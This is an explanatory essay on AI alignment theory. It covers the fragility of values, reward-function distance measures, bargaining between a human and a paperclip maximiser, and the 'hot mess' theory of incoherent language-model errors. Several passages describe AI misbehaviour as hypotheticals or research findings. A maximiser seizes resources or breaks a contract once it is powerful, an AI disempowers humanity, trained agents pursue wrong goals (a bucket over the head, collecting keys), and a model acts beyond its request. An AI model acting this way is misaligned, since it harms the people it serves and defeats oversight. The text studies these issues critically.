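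Such differences could easily arise when machines learn from human judgements. A woman saving for her retirement may be pleased every time her savings grow. A machine that concluded she wanted larger savings for their own sake would never let her spend the money. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a formal example in which even slightly confusing means with ends leads to severe misalignment once an agent optimises for what it has learned.

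### From machines to other people

Carlsmith points out that the argument from Goodhart's law applies to any two sets of values that differ, so it applies between people as well as between people and AIs. Some of his own friends would be content with a future of blissful illusions, which Yudkowsky thinks would be worth almost nothing. If those friends kept this view after careful thought, they would be paperclip maximisers by Yudkowsky's standards.

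The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral systems to train lines that share stations in the city centre and then run to opposite suburbs. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor. But a utilitarian with unlimited power might fill the universe with rats on heroin, and a believer might put everyone to singing hymns inside giant jewelled cubes. Utilitarians can also disagree with each other. Those who want as much happiness as possible support many of the same charities as those who want only to prevent suffering, but the second group would find an empty universe hard to improve on and might not much mind one full of paperclips.

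People do have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, which the maximiser lacks. Carlsmith accepts this but says nobody has shown that the similarities are great enough to keep their values from diverging. Yudkowsky expects an AI's values to drift because the world corrects false beliefs but doesn't correct values in the same way. As the AI resolves conflicts between its aims, it could therefore end up with any of a great many sets of values. Humans also have conflicting aims, so the same could happen to us. Two people who love happiness might arrive at slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, and each would then see the other as filling the galaxies with the wrong thing.

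Selfishness raises the same problem without any philosophical theory. Two complete egoists, Bob and Sally, could have identical characters and still want incompatible things, because each cares only about their own flourishing.

### From other people to oneself

Someone who accepts that small differences in values would ruin the future might decide that only she can be trusted with it. But she may read a novel, fall in love or feel ill, and her own values will then be very slightly different. By the same reasoning, she can't trust the person she will be next week, so she has to take over the universe now. Carlsmith calls this attitude a deeper atheism because it puts no faith in anyone but one's present self. Yudkowsky, by contrast, has some faith in other human beings.

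Carlsmith doesn't hold this view, and he says that Yudkowsky doesn't either. He is describing a pull towards it that comes from several assumptions taken together, including that value is fragile, that some agent will optimise the future very hard, and that nothing outside us guides reflection. People can resist the pull by rejecting one of these assumptions or by finding evidence that human values converge. In his next essay, Carlsmith uses "misaligned" to describe an agent that we couldn't trust to optimise the universe hard for its idealised values, meaning the values it would have if it were fully informed and had reflected by its own standards.

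Carlsmith is wary of asking whether other people are misaligned in this sense. To answer, we have to imagine that someone becomes superintelligent, turns all her motives into one consistent utility function and rearranges the galaxies to suit it, with no one able to object. Few people would want an acquaintance to do this, but their reluctance is very little evidence about what the acquaintance is like. Human societies rely partly on shared norms and partly on preventing anyone from getting that much power, and have never relied on everyone having the same utility function. Carlsmith therefore suggests that the alignment problem is partly about the balance of power. He also expects that a great many humans, even as dictators of the universe, would produce a much better outcome than a paperclip maximiser would.

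He doesn't think a balance of power is enough, though. If a maximiser of staples and a maximiser of drawing pins kept each other in check, all the humans might still be dead. People who care about other things need at least enough power to protect themselves.

### Ann, Ben and Cal

An invented example, not taken from any of these works, can show how much a judgement of misalignment depends on who makes it. A town has 100 units of money to spend, x on music and y on gardens. Ann values x + 0.9y, so she slightly prefers music. Ben values 0.9x + y, so he slightly prefers gardens. Cal cares only about open-air concerts, which each need one unit of music and one of gardens, so the value he gets is the smaller of x and y. Percentages in the table are shares of the highest value each person could get.

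| Who decides | Music, gardens | Value to Ann | Value to Ben | Value to Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 100, 0 | 100 (100%) | 90 (90%) | 0 (0%) |
| Ben | 0, 100 | 90 (90%) | 100 (100%) | 0 (0%) |
| Cal | 50, 50 | 95 (95%) | 95 (95%) | 50 (100%) |

If Ann runs the town, Ben loses little and Cal loses everything. For Cal, Ann is about as bad as a paperclip maximiser. But if Cal runs the town, Ann still gets 95% of what she could have had. So misalignment between two agents can be severe in one direction and mild in the other. Its severity depends on whose values are used to judge it, but it is still a matter of degree, and anyone, including Ben, can work out that Ann is worse for Cal than Cal is for Ann.

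Cal's values are fragile because he needs both ingredients and loses everything if either is missing, much as Yudkowsky thinks a future without novelty would be worthless. Ann's values aren't fragile, because she can nearly always make up for less of one ingredient with more of the other. Two agents can therefore differ about the same things and disagree about whether the difference is a disaster.

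Suppose Ann also cares a little about Cal getting what he wants, and adds 0.11 to her score for every concert. Spending everything on music still scores 100, but an even split now scores 95 + (0.11 × 50) = 100.5, so she splits the money evenly and Cal gets everything he could want. If she added only 0.09, the even split would score 99.5 and Cal would get nothing. A tiny change in Ann's values can leave Cal with everything or nothing, so an argument based only on the changes that hurt him is too pessimistic.

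Cal could also limit what Ann decides. If she has to choose between a 50–50 split and one with 40 units for music and 60 for gardens, she prefers the 50–50 split, by 95 to 94, and so does he. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) finds more generally that one can potentially tolerate greater misalignment in an agent by delegating only a limited range of decisions to it.

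### What a distance can measure

Misalignment comes in degrees, so a neutral standard might be a number that measures how far apart two agents' values are, whoever does the measuring. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains why the simplest method, comparing the agents' scores for each outcome and combining the differences, is misleading. Multiplying all Ann's scores by a thousand would leave her choices unchanged, but the method would place her very far from her former self. It would also place an agent that scores each paperclip at +0.001 very close to one that scores it at −0.001, though they want opposite things.

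Skalse and colleagues therefore standardise reward functions before comparing them. They first remove differences that never change how an agent ranks its plans. For example, a delivery robot could gain extra points for approaching its depot and lose them for moving away, with the points set so that every plan from the same starting place gains the same total. They then divide each function by the size of its remaining numbers, so that scale doesn't matter, and measure the distance between the results.

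They prove that a small distance between two reward functions limits how much one agent can lose, in the worst case, if the other's reward function guides the choices, and that a large distance means a large loss is possible. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that without the second guarantee, two reward functions could be far apart even though confusing them would do little harm. Any other distance with both guarantees must agree with theirs to within constant factors, so the choice of formula is not very arbitrary.

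A human and a paperclip maximiser could both do this calculation and would get the same answer, provided that they had agreed on the environment, including which actions lead to which results. An earlier distance, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), doesn't depend on what actions lead to, but it still needs a decision about how much weight to give each situation. Its last step uses the formula

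D = √((1 − ρ) / 2),

where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of scores. D is 0 if the scores rise and fall exactly together and 1 if they are exactly opposed.

We can apply this formula to the town, giving equal weight to each outcome. The table compares the three ways of spending the money and a fourth case in which the mayor loses all of it and everyone scores zero.

| Outcomes compared | Distance from Ann to Ben | Distance from Ann to Cal |
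|---|---|---|
| All music, all gardens, half of each | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| The same three, and losing all the money | 0.09 | 0.58 |

In the top row, Ben's preferences are the exact opposite of Ann's, because every unit that moves from music to gardens makes her 0.1 worse off and him 0.1 better off. In the bottom row, their preferences are almost the same, because they would both hate to lose the money. Both calculations are correct, but they compare different outcomes, and the formula doesn't determine which outcomes to compare. By including enough cases in which an asteroid destroys all the people and all the paperclips, we could make a human and a maximiser look closely aligned.

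The choice of scale causes a similar problem. The percentages in the earlier table are measured from zero, which represents losing all the money. If we measure instead from the worst way of spending it all, Ann's scale runs from 90 to 100, so Ben's plan gives her 0% of what is at stake and Cal's gives her 50%. Cross and colleagues also need a shared scale, and they assume that the human's numbers and the agent's are already on one.

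A distance is also the same in both directions, so it can't show that Ann would ruin Cal while Cal would barely inconvenience Ann. Like the measure in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, it can't show whose values are at fault.

### Would people agree if they thought for longer?

Carlsmith's argument would not extend far from AI to other people if people's idealised values converged. Many moral disputes rest on disagreements about facts. Two people may differ about euthanasia only because they predict different consequences, and better information could reconcile them. The research organisation Forethought discusses the hope of convergence at length in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) and is mostly sceptical.

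People today agree that health and wealth are good, but both are useful for almost any purpose. Forethought expects the agreement to weaken as people get better at obtaining exactly what they want. A life designed for the greatest possible pleasure might contain hardly any preferences, which would make it no use to someone who thinks a good life consists in satisfying preferences. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and those whose values are close now may end up far apart after much more of it.

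Two people who became classical utilitarians could still disagree about what pleasure is, which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or machine produce them most efficiently. They would also have to choose how to reflect, including how far to trust an intuition that conflicts with a simple theory. If there are no moral facts, Forethought sees no reason why everyone should make the same choices. If there are, people's beliefs are more likely to converge, but people may not care to act on those beliefs. Some might avoid finding out what morality requires, as people avoid lectures about giving to charity.

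Forethought is pessimistic partly because it thinks only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so near-agreement would not be enough. That worry is reasonable for someone with values like Cal's, but Ann and Ben could disagree forever and each still get at least 90% of what they wanted.

If human values did converge, the phrase "human values" would refer to one thing, and the three judges might agree about the steel. But they wouldn't have a neutral standard for judging the maximiser, which might reflect for a million years and still want paperclips, but pursue them more efficiently. Convergence among humans, aliens and machines with very different starting points would be more impressive. It could mean that they had all found the same truth, though they might also have been under the same pressures.

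### Wanting enough

Agents with different values conflict much less if their wants can be fully satisfied. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible could use every tonne of steel in the galaxy, but one that wants at least one paperclip needs very little steel, and humans would have no reason to fear it. Carlsmith mentions the possibility that people's selfish wants will saturate in this way, leaving more impartial values to decide what happens to the rest of the universe. He adds that if saturation solves the problem between humans, we should ask whether we can give AIs values that saturate too.

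Forethought gives an economic reason why very rich people might spend most of their money on others. A second house does less for its owner than the first, but the thousandth person lifted out of poverty matters as much as the first. Yet the world's billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year. That is 6% of the $800 billion they could give each year without getting poorer, if their total wealth is around $16 trillion, as Forethought estimates, and earns a 5% return.

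Some selfish wants have no natural limit either. A person may want twice as many years of bliss, or more shrines to himself than his rival has. In a very rich society, any such wants will tend to absorb the resources left after everyone's more modest wants have been met.

### Working for a maximiser

Matthew Barnett raised a different objection in a comment on Carlsmith's essay. If adding powerful beings who don't share our values is bad for us, and if humans don't share one another's values, then ordinary population growth is bad for us too, since every baby slightly reduces our share of the world's power. Barnett doubts that he would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion. He thinks the argument against adding such AIs needs at least some revision if it also implies that population growth is bad, though he allows that AIs might be more warlike than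 people or band together against them.

The comparison with babies is a good reply to the claim that every additional being with different values makes us worse off. It is a weaker reply to the fear that a single agent will take control of everything, because no baby could do that.

Bakers and plumbers help people whose values they don't share, because they get paid. An agent can be called "aligned" with someone if it does what they want as part of a bargain like this, or if it does what they want because it has the same values. A paperclip maximiser could be aligned in the first sense if it worked in an office and spent its wages on wire to make paperclips, and its employer would not need to make it care about anything else.

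In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) argues that agents competing for power may each expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. Suppose Ann and Cal fight for control of the town, each has an even chance of winning, and the fight uses up 10 of the 100 units. Ann can expect (0.5 × 90) + (0.5 × 85.5) = 87.75, and Cal can expect (0.5 × 0) + (0.5 × 45) = 22.5. If they agree to spend 75 units on music and 25 on gardens, Ann gets 97.5 and Cal gets 25. Both gain, even though neither cares any more than before about what the other wants.

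People with more similar values don't always gain more from bargaining with each other. Once Ann and Ben have decided to spend all the money, they have nothing to offer each other, since whatever one gains the other loses. Forethought gives the example of two people who worship different gods. Despite their apparent similarity, either might do better trading with an environmentalist, who wouldn't mind which god they worshipped. Forethought also warns that bargaining creates opportunities for threats. For example, someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extract money from someone who does.

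Bargains also depend on each side having something the other wants. Yudkowsky expects AIs to become so much more powerful than humans that we will have almost nothing to offer them and no way to defend ourselves. The maximiser would then stop working for its employer. Before then, the employer might not be able to tell which kind of alignment it had, because a maximiser that needs its wages and a machine that shares its employer's values would both do the work.

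### Green tea and world domination

Thorstad argues that a sense of "misaligned" wide enough to cover a system that slightly overvalues green tea can't support a prediction that AI will permanently disempower humanity. Almost any system would be misaligned in this sense, so it is easy to believe that people will build misaligned systems, but hard to believe that such systems in general would try to take over the world. Someone who predicts a takeover because systems will be misaligned needs a stronger sense of the word, and then has to show that people will build systems that are misaligned in that sense.

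Thorstad suggests two possibilities. In catastrophic underweighting, an agent sees much less harm than it should in some kinds of human disempowerment. In rapid swamping, it may see the harm but care so much about something else that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm. For example, a system might count humanity's disempowerment as a million times worse than one cup of green tea is good. It would be safe as long as taking over the world yielded fewer than a million extra cups.

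An AI wouldn't necessarily disempower humanity just because power would be useful to it. Thorstad says that money would be useful to him, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. An AI would disempower humanity only if it cared so little about such things that it considered the gain in power worth the harm.

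There is some evidence that training can give systems the wrong goals. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to use keys to open chests and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. But he argues that many of these examples involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the degree of misalignment that disempowerment would require. He adds that language models understand what people mean much better. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

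That conversation is weak evidence because it shows only that the model could state the moral objection, not that the objection would affect its behaviour. Thorstad's point about the word "misaligned" is much stronger because it would hold even if the model had given a monstrous answer.

Someone who believes that value is fragile could reply that extreme optimisation makes slight misalignment severe. A system that liked green tea only a little too much might, once it was powerful enough, turn every farm over to tea and keep people drinking it all day. It would do this only if it valued the ten-billionth cup about as much as the first, had no other values strong enough to restrain it, and was in a position to seize the farms. Someone might be able to show that a future AI will meet all these conditions, but calling it misaligned doesn't show that it will meet any of them.

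## Three people dividing a pie: whether a fair procedure is neutral

Agents who disagree about what is worth having might still agree on a fair way to divide things. In Yudkowsky's *By Which It May Be Judged*, three people spot an unclaimed pie at the same moment. Zaire wants all of it. Yancy thinks a third each is fair. Xannon thinks the fair division gives equal weight to everyone's idea of fairness.

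Xannon's procedure gives most of the pie to Zaire, even though Xannon sounds like the most neutral of the three because he puts nobody's opinion ahead of anyone else's.

### Weighing every opinion equally

Call Zaire's share z. Zaire thinks it should be 1, and Yancy thinks it should be 1/3. Xannon thinks it should be whatever the procedure produces, which is z itself. The procedure averages the three opinions, so

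z = (1 + 1/3 + z) / 3,

which gives z = 2/3. For Yancy's share the opinions are 0, 1/3 and whatever the procedure produces, which gives 1/6, and Xannon also gets 1/6. Zaire ends up with four times as much as either of the others because he asked for the most.

In an earlier version of the story, *The Bedrock of Fairness* (2008), Yudkowsky has Zaire ask for only half. If Zaire would leave the others a quarter each, Xannon's procedure gives him 5/12 of the pie, but he could raise his share to 2/3 by demanding all of it. One reader pointed out that Zaire could wait for the others to state their views before claiming everything. Yancy could protect himself by claiming everything too, but then he and Zaire would get half each and Xannon would get nothing. If all three claim everything, they get a third each, but none of them is giving an honest opinion about fairness.

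The procedure also works only if somebody doesn't share Xannon's view. If all three people held it, the equation would be z = (z + z + z) / 3, which is true of any division. Yudkowsky makes the same criticism when he says that defining fairness as whatever everyone thinks is fair is like defining numbers as whatever anyone thinks is a number. Such a definition seems to make sense only because people already have some idea of what fairness or a number is.

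Xannon could refuse to count Zaire's answer, on the grounds that wanting the whole pie isn't an opinion about fairness. The average would then be a third each. But Xannon would need a test for what counts as an opinion about fairness, and Zaire could reasonably suspect that the test had Yancy's answer built into it.

### Why thirds?

Yudkowsky agrees with Yancy. The story mentions no difference in work or need, and he thinks that in a case this simple, fairness just means dividing the pie equally. If Zaire says it is fair for him to have the whole pie, he is using "fair" to mean something else, and he and Yancy want different things. He hasn't made a mistake in arithmetic or misunderstood the situation.

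The paperclip maximiser could agree that an equal division is fair in our sense and still ignore it, much as Harman's visitors could understand human ethics and still attack people.

The philosopher Pigliucci (2013), in *LessWrong on morality and logic*, agrees about dividing the pie into thirds but rejects Yudkowsky's claim that moral judgement is logic "all the way down". Logic has to start from axioms, and we can't derive from logic or physics that life is better than paperclips. Pigliucci thinks the axioms come from the biology of conscious social animals like us. This seems a plausible explanation of why people find equal shares so natural, but it doesn't apply to the maximiser.

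To divide something equally, we also have to know how many parties there are. Another reader of the earlier story asked why Zaire shouldn't split himself in two, collect a quarter of the pie for each half and then merge again. People can't do this, but a computer program can copy itself. A maximiser running on 99 computers might claim 99 of 100 shares, leaving one for the human. She would object that the copies are one party because they all want the same thing, but by that reasoning a husband and wife who agreed about everything would have to share one slice.

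People who agree on equal division must still decide what to divide equally. Giving everyone in the world the same amount of insulin would be absurd, since most people don't need any. Yudkowsky mentions a case where the pie can keep only one of three starving people alive. If they split it into thirds, all three would die, so he suggests flipping a three-sided coin to give each person an equal chance of getting the whole pie.

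### Bargaining over the steel

Economists and mathematicians have proposed rules for dividing things between parties who value them differently. Suppose a human and a paperclip maximiser have to share one unit of steel, and neither gets any unless they agree. If the human's share is s, the maximiser gets 1 − s. The maximiser's utility equals its share, because twice as much steel makes twice as many paperclips. The human's utility is √s, because her first bridge matters more to her than her tenth. She would be as happy with a quarter of the steel for certain as with a coin toss for all of it, since √(1/4) = 1/2, while the maximiser would need half for certain to be as satisfied as with the coin toss.

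In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains, measured from what each would get without a deal. Here the product is

√s × (1 − s),

which is largest when s is 1/3. To see why, start from equal halves and move a hundredth of the steel to the maximiser. The human loses about 1% of her utility and the maximiser gains 2%, so the product rises. When the human has a third, the same transfer costs her about 1.5% and gains the maximiser 1.5%, so moving more steel no longer helps.

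Nash derived his rule from conditions that look impartial. The parties shouldn't miss a deal that would be better for both. If their positions are identical, they should do equally well. Doubling one party's utilities shouldn't change the outcome. And removing deals the parties wouldn't have chosen shouldn't change which deal they choose.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky rejected the last condition in 1975. Under their rule, each party gets the same fraction of the most it could have gained. The human and the maximiser could each have gained a utility of at most 1, so the rule gives them equal utility. That means √s = 1 − s, and the human receives about 0.38 of the steel.

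The two rules differ more if a law forbids the human to own more than 0.4 of the steel. Under Nash's rule she still gets 1/3, because the law rules out only deals that the parties wouldn't have made. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule her share drops from 0.38 to 0.23, even though the law would have allowed her to keep 0.38, because the most she could gain is now smaller. What a party could have gained seems relevant to what it can reasonably ask for, but it also seems odd for the human to lose steel because of a limit higher than the share she would have received.

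A third rule is to add the two utilities and choose the division with the largest total. The sum √s + (1 − s) is largest when the human gets a quarter of the steel. But this result depends on the units we choose for each utility, which are arbitrary. If we write the human's utility as 2√s, she gets all the steel, and if we double the maximiser's utility instead, she gets a sixteenth. So the rule is less impartial than it may seem, even though it counts a unit of utility the same whoever has it. To use it, someone must first decide how much a bridge means to the human compared with what paperclips mean to the maximiser, and the two parties have no obvious way to agree on that.

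The table gives the human's share under each rule.

| Rule | Neither gets anything without a deal | The same, with the human's utility written as 2√s | The maximiser can get 0.4 without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Nash | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Kalai and Smorodinsky | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Largest total | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Under both Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's, the human would get half if her utility equalled her share. She gets less because her utility is the square root of her share, which could mean that extra steel matters less to her or that she is more afraid of ending up with none. The first might be a fair reason to give her less, but the second looks more like exploiting her fear. Both rules treat the two cases alike because they use only the utility function, which is the same in each.

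### What the maximiser could take alone

The last column of the table shows what happens when the maximiser can secure 0.4 of the steel by itself, while the human can still secure nothing. Nash's product becomes √s × (0.6 − s), and the human's share falls from 1/3 to 1/5. The maximiser needs the steel no more than before, and gets a larger share only because it can now secure more without an agreement. If it could secure 0.97 alone, the human would get 0.01.

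Adding up the utilities lets her keep her quarter only if the maximiser accepts the deal, and a maximiser that could get 0.8 alone would refuse to settle for 0.75. A rule for dividing the steel can leave out power, but if the parties have to accept the result voluntarily, power will affect whether they do.

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to base morality on bargaining in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He wanted to show that people who cared nothing for one another would still have reason to accept moral limits on what they did. With two parties, his principle gives the same result as Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Each party gives up the same fraction of what it could have gained, 38% in the original case.

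Gauthier also restricts what a party can claim before bargaining begins. It can count what it would have produced by itself, but not what it could get only by making the other party worse off. If the maximiser would dig its 0.4 with its own machines, the human's share is 0.23. If it would get the 0.4 by forcing her to dig, the bargain starts from zero and she receives 0.38. He argues that people won't willingly keep an agreement that rests on coercion. He imagines masters who free their slaves in exchange for a promise to go on serving them. Once the masters have put away their whips, the former slaves have no reason to keep the promise.

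He still has to explain why anyone would keep a fair agreement when they could get more by cheating. He answers that agents can partly see what sort of agent they are dealing with. Suppose the human has to do her share of the work first, after which the maximiser could take everything. If she can see that it is trustworthy, they make a deal and it gets 0.62. If it plans to cheat, it gets 1 when she fails to notice and 0 when she notices and refuses to deal. The maximiser therefore does better by being trustworthy if she would notice a plan to cheat more than 38% of the time.

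This result is attractive because it holds even if the maximiser doesn't care about her, but the maximiser must need her, and she must be reasonably good at spotting cheats. Gauthier accepted that animals and people too severely disabled to contribute fall outside a morality of mutual advantage. Many readers conclude that morality must be more than mutual advantage. A machine that could do everything for itself might put all humans in the same position.

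### Principles for people who disagree

Gauthier begins with what the parties can gain from each other, whereas Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, begins with the conviction that people are free and equal, and asks how they could choose principles for AI when they disagree about morality. He thinks discovering the true moral theory wouldn't be enough, because whoever discovered it probably couldn't convince everyone else by evidence and reason alone, and so would have to impose it. He calls the problem of alignment "political not metaphysical" in the sense that the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse as fair.

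One possibility is what the political philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles for different reasons. One person may support human rights because she thinks life is sacred, and another because he thinks rights promote welfare. Gabriel finds this promising but incomplete, because most people agree that nobody should attack them but agree less about what others owe them beyond that. He also cites a 2019 survey of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they converged on five principles, including transparency, fairness and privacy. But the documents interpreted those principles in considerably different ways, and companies had written more of them than any other group. Zaire and Yancy could likewise both sign a statement that the pie should be divided fairly and still disagree about which division is fair.

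Gabriel also considers Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their place in society or their moral beliefs. He thinks they would probably want AI to be safe, and might want it to benefit the worst-off most. We can try something similar with the steel, though Gabriel's account is about people, not maximisers. A chooser with an equal chance of being either party who wanted the highest expected utility would maximise the sum of the two utilities, which gives the human a quarter of the steel. If she wanted the worse-off party to have as much utility as possible, she would give the human 0.38. If she wanted that party to have as much steel as possible, she would divide the steel in half. Not knowing which party she will be stops her from favouring herself, but she still needs a view about risk and about what makes someone badly off.

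The parties could also vote. Zaire and Yancy might vote to take half the pie each and leave Xannon with nothing. Xannon could then offer Yancy two thirds and keep one third, and both would vote for that. Zaire could respond by offering Xannon two thirds and keeping one third, which would also win. But Zaire and Yancy would then both prefer their original plan. Each voter has consistent preferences, but the group's preferences are circular, like those of the trader with three paintings. Gabriel notes that economists have proved more general results of this kind, showing that any rule for combining people's rankings violates some mild-looking condition. He still sees a point in voting, because people who vote for a principle have endorsed it, and this gives the principle a legitimacy that a good argument alone would not.

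### Who gets a say

Since a system can suit some people and fail others, LaCroix thinks it is a mistake to talk of "solving" alignment. He concludes that institutions have to keep deciding what counts as aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs, and that the people affected need ways to challenge those decisions.

LaCroix objects to how developers commonly train language models on human feedback, because the training aims at people's average preferences and obscures their disagreements. This averaging is a little like Xannon's procedure. He mentions alternatives such as jury learning, which keeps the judgements of several evaluators separate. This seems an improvement, but someone still has to choose the evaluators.

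His example of predictive policing shows why that matters. A system meant to reduce crime uses past arrests to predict where crime will occur and sends police there. Districts that have had more police have more arrests on record, so the system sends even more police there, and they make more arrests. The residents have the strongest interest in correcting this but the least power to do so. They are like a fourth hungry person in the forest whom nobody has told about the pie. Even a fair vote among the first three wouldn't help her. The three could vote on whether to include her, but they would first have to decide whether she could vote on that question.

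LaCroix expects alignment to get harder as systems become more general, spread into more parts of life and affect more kinds of people. He contrasts such systems with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a narrow task that is easy to specify. He offers this as a structural claim, not a theorem. He seems likely to be right at least about disagreement, since the more people a decision affects, the less likely they are to want the same thing.

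### Paperclips in the back garden

Liberal societies often avoid having to settle what people should want. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith imagines a sect of kind, cooperative and scrupulously law-abiding people whose main ambition is to make paperclips with whatever they own. Others may think this wasteful, but by ordinary liberal standards it is none of the neighbours' business. Carlsmith calls desires about what other people do with what is properly theirs "meddling preferences".

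Carlsmith uses the sect to separate two fears about paperclip maximisers. One is that they will kill people, steal and overthrow governments. The other is that they will gain so much power that most of the future goes to paperclips. Only the first necessarily involves violating the boundaries that let people with different values live together, though people often treat both as the single problem of AI having the wrong values. The sect might come to control most of the universe by working harder than everyone else and trading honestly, while other people kept large and secure gardens of their own. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it would be much more like losing a competition than suffering an invasion, and wouldn't justify the same violence in response.

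On this approach, we judge agents by what they do to one another, whatever they want. The sect does nothing wrong by making paperclips, but stealing steel is wrong even if the thief uses it to build a hospital. The approach is a poor standard for finding faults in an agent's values, because a peaceful maximiser and a peaceful bridge-builder would both pass. It might still settle many of the conflicts that make people want such a standard.

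Carlsmith thinks a nice agent respects other people's boundaries and also gives some weight to what they want, just because they want it. If a man woke up among peaceful aliens who spent all their resources on paperclips, Carlsmith thinks he should probably leave them alone, even if he could take over and make something better. Carlsmith also thinks that if we came to share the world with AIs that mattered morally, their different values alone wouldn't justify denying them any influence, because the same reason would exclude many humans.

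Carlsmith doesn't want to give equal weight to every preference, because some people are sadists. Nobody may torture children, even in their own garden, and he expects the same to apply to digital minds that can suffer. There are also disputes about what belongs to whom, such as whether a government may tax rich paperclip makers to help poor staple makers. He says liberal norms are not a fully "neutral arbiter", and that drawing these lines probably requires specifically human values. He also doubts these norms are enough for a good future, since a world could respect everyone's property and still lose all its love and joy.

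### Keeping a deal with a maximiser

A maximiser would treat liberal norms only as a means to more paperclips. It would respect the human's garden only while she could defend it, then dig it up for the iron. Carlsmith accepts that the practical benefits of such norms often depend on the parties having roughly comparable power. He thinks humans and AIs might have comparable power for some crucial period, and that AIs with a stake in the outcome would have more reason to cooperate.

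Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a modus vivendi, a truce that the parties keep only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. In an overlapping consensus, each side would keep to the terms even if it became much stronger. A liberal human could offer the maximiser that commitment, but the maximiser could offer her only a truce. Her preference for living peacefully with those who disagree with her is one of her values, and the maximiser doesn't share it.

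Even so, they can share a standard. Suppose they sign a contract that gives the human 0.38 of the steel, and the maximiser then takes 0.7 for itself. The maximiser can see as clearly as the human that it has broken the contract, and so can a third party who cares about neither bridges nor paperclips. They can use the contract as a standard without agreeing about what steel is for or having signed for the same reasons. The contract also doesn't have to bind every possible agent. A treaty between two countries can be useful to both without giving a third country any reason to obey it.

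The contract is less neutral about its terms. If the maximiser had been able to get 0.4 on its own, the human might have accepted 0.23, and they could have agreed just as easily about whether either of them had broken the contract.

The human might one day become strong enough to take back all the steel. A maximiser in her position would do so. If she is nice in Carlsmith's sense, she has a reason to leave the maximiser its share, but that reason comes from her own values.

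## Errors of language models: a wrong goal or no consistent goal

A paperclip maximiser that breaks its contract to get more steel has a clear goal. Suppose a language model manages the steel instead. Given the same request on different days, it usually sends the steel to the bridge, but sometimes to a hospital that nobody asked for. One observer might say that it has the wrong goal, and another that it has no consistent goal. The difference matters to anyone who thinks alignment is about avoiding minds with the wrong values, because a model with no consistent goal would seem to need better reasoning, not better values.

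In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) investigated whether language models' errors more typically come from a wrong goal or from the lack of a consistent goal. They worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and started from a theory that one of them had proposed three years earlier.

### Are cleverer agents more consistent?

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher, noticed that the usual story about paperclips assumes a very intelligent machine would also be "supercoherent", pursuing its goals much more consistently than any person or institution. He doubted this because people, who seem to be the cleverest creatures on the planet, often undermine their own plans and change their minds. According to his "hot mess theory", the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be.

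He tested the theory by surveying 14 volunteers with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. Some of them listed a total of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked the entries by intelligence and six ranked them by coherence, without knowing the theory. Among living creatures, institutions and machine learning models alike, the entries ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

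Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment. The volunteers mostly agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, perhaps because they understood the question differently. The question asked both how well a single utility function explains an entity's behaviour and how much the entity undermines itself. A company with a hundred unrelated projects might be poorly explained by a single utility function and still rarely undermine itself. People may also find the plans of more intelligent creatures harder to follow. As Sohl-Dickstein says, crows could be as coherent as sea anemones, though we understand less of what crows do.

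How the institutions were chosen could have produced a similar pattern by itself. If an institution can become prominent by being either clever or single-minded, a list of prominent institutions will leave out most of those that are neither. Cleverness and single-mindedness will then seem to trade off among the institutions on the list, even if the two are unrelated in general.

Sohl-Dickstein calls an agent misaligned if it narrowly pursues the wrong goal or if it pursues no consistent goal. He thinks the first kind could threaten human existence, whereas the second would cause something more like industrial accidents. The second kind would also be less likely to surprise anyone, because it would behave erratically from the start.

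An erratic agent can be more dangerous than a coherent one if it is much more capable. Sohl-Dickstein accepts this, and suggests that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its ability multiplied by the share of that ability it applies coherently. For example, an agent with 10 units of ability that applies 80% of them coherently has an effectiveness of 8, while one with 100 units that applies 25% of them coherently has an effectiveness of 25. A reader of Sohl-Dickstein's essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, objected that its argument seems to imply that powerful agents can't harm weaker ones. The objection is a little unfair given what Sohl-Dickstein accepts, but agents with muddled priorities can do great harm to weaker ones, as the sailors who helped to wipe out the dodo probably did.

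### Bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues wanted to measure consistency directly instead of asking for people's opinions. The idea they used also applies to bathroom scales. Scales that always read three kilos too heavy have a bias. Scales that read three kilos too heavy half the time and three kilos too light the other half are right on average, but their readings have a high variance. The average squared error is 9 in both cases, but it consists entirely of bias in the first and entirely of variance in the second. In general,

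error = bias² + variance,

and Hägele and colleagues define

error-incoherence = variance / error.

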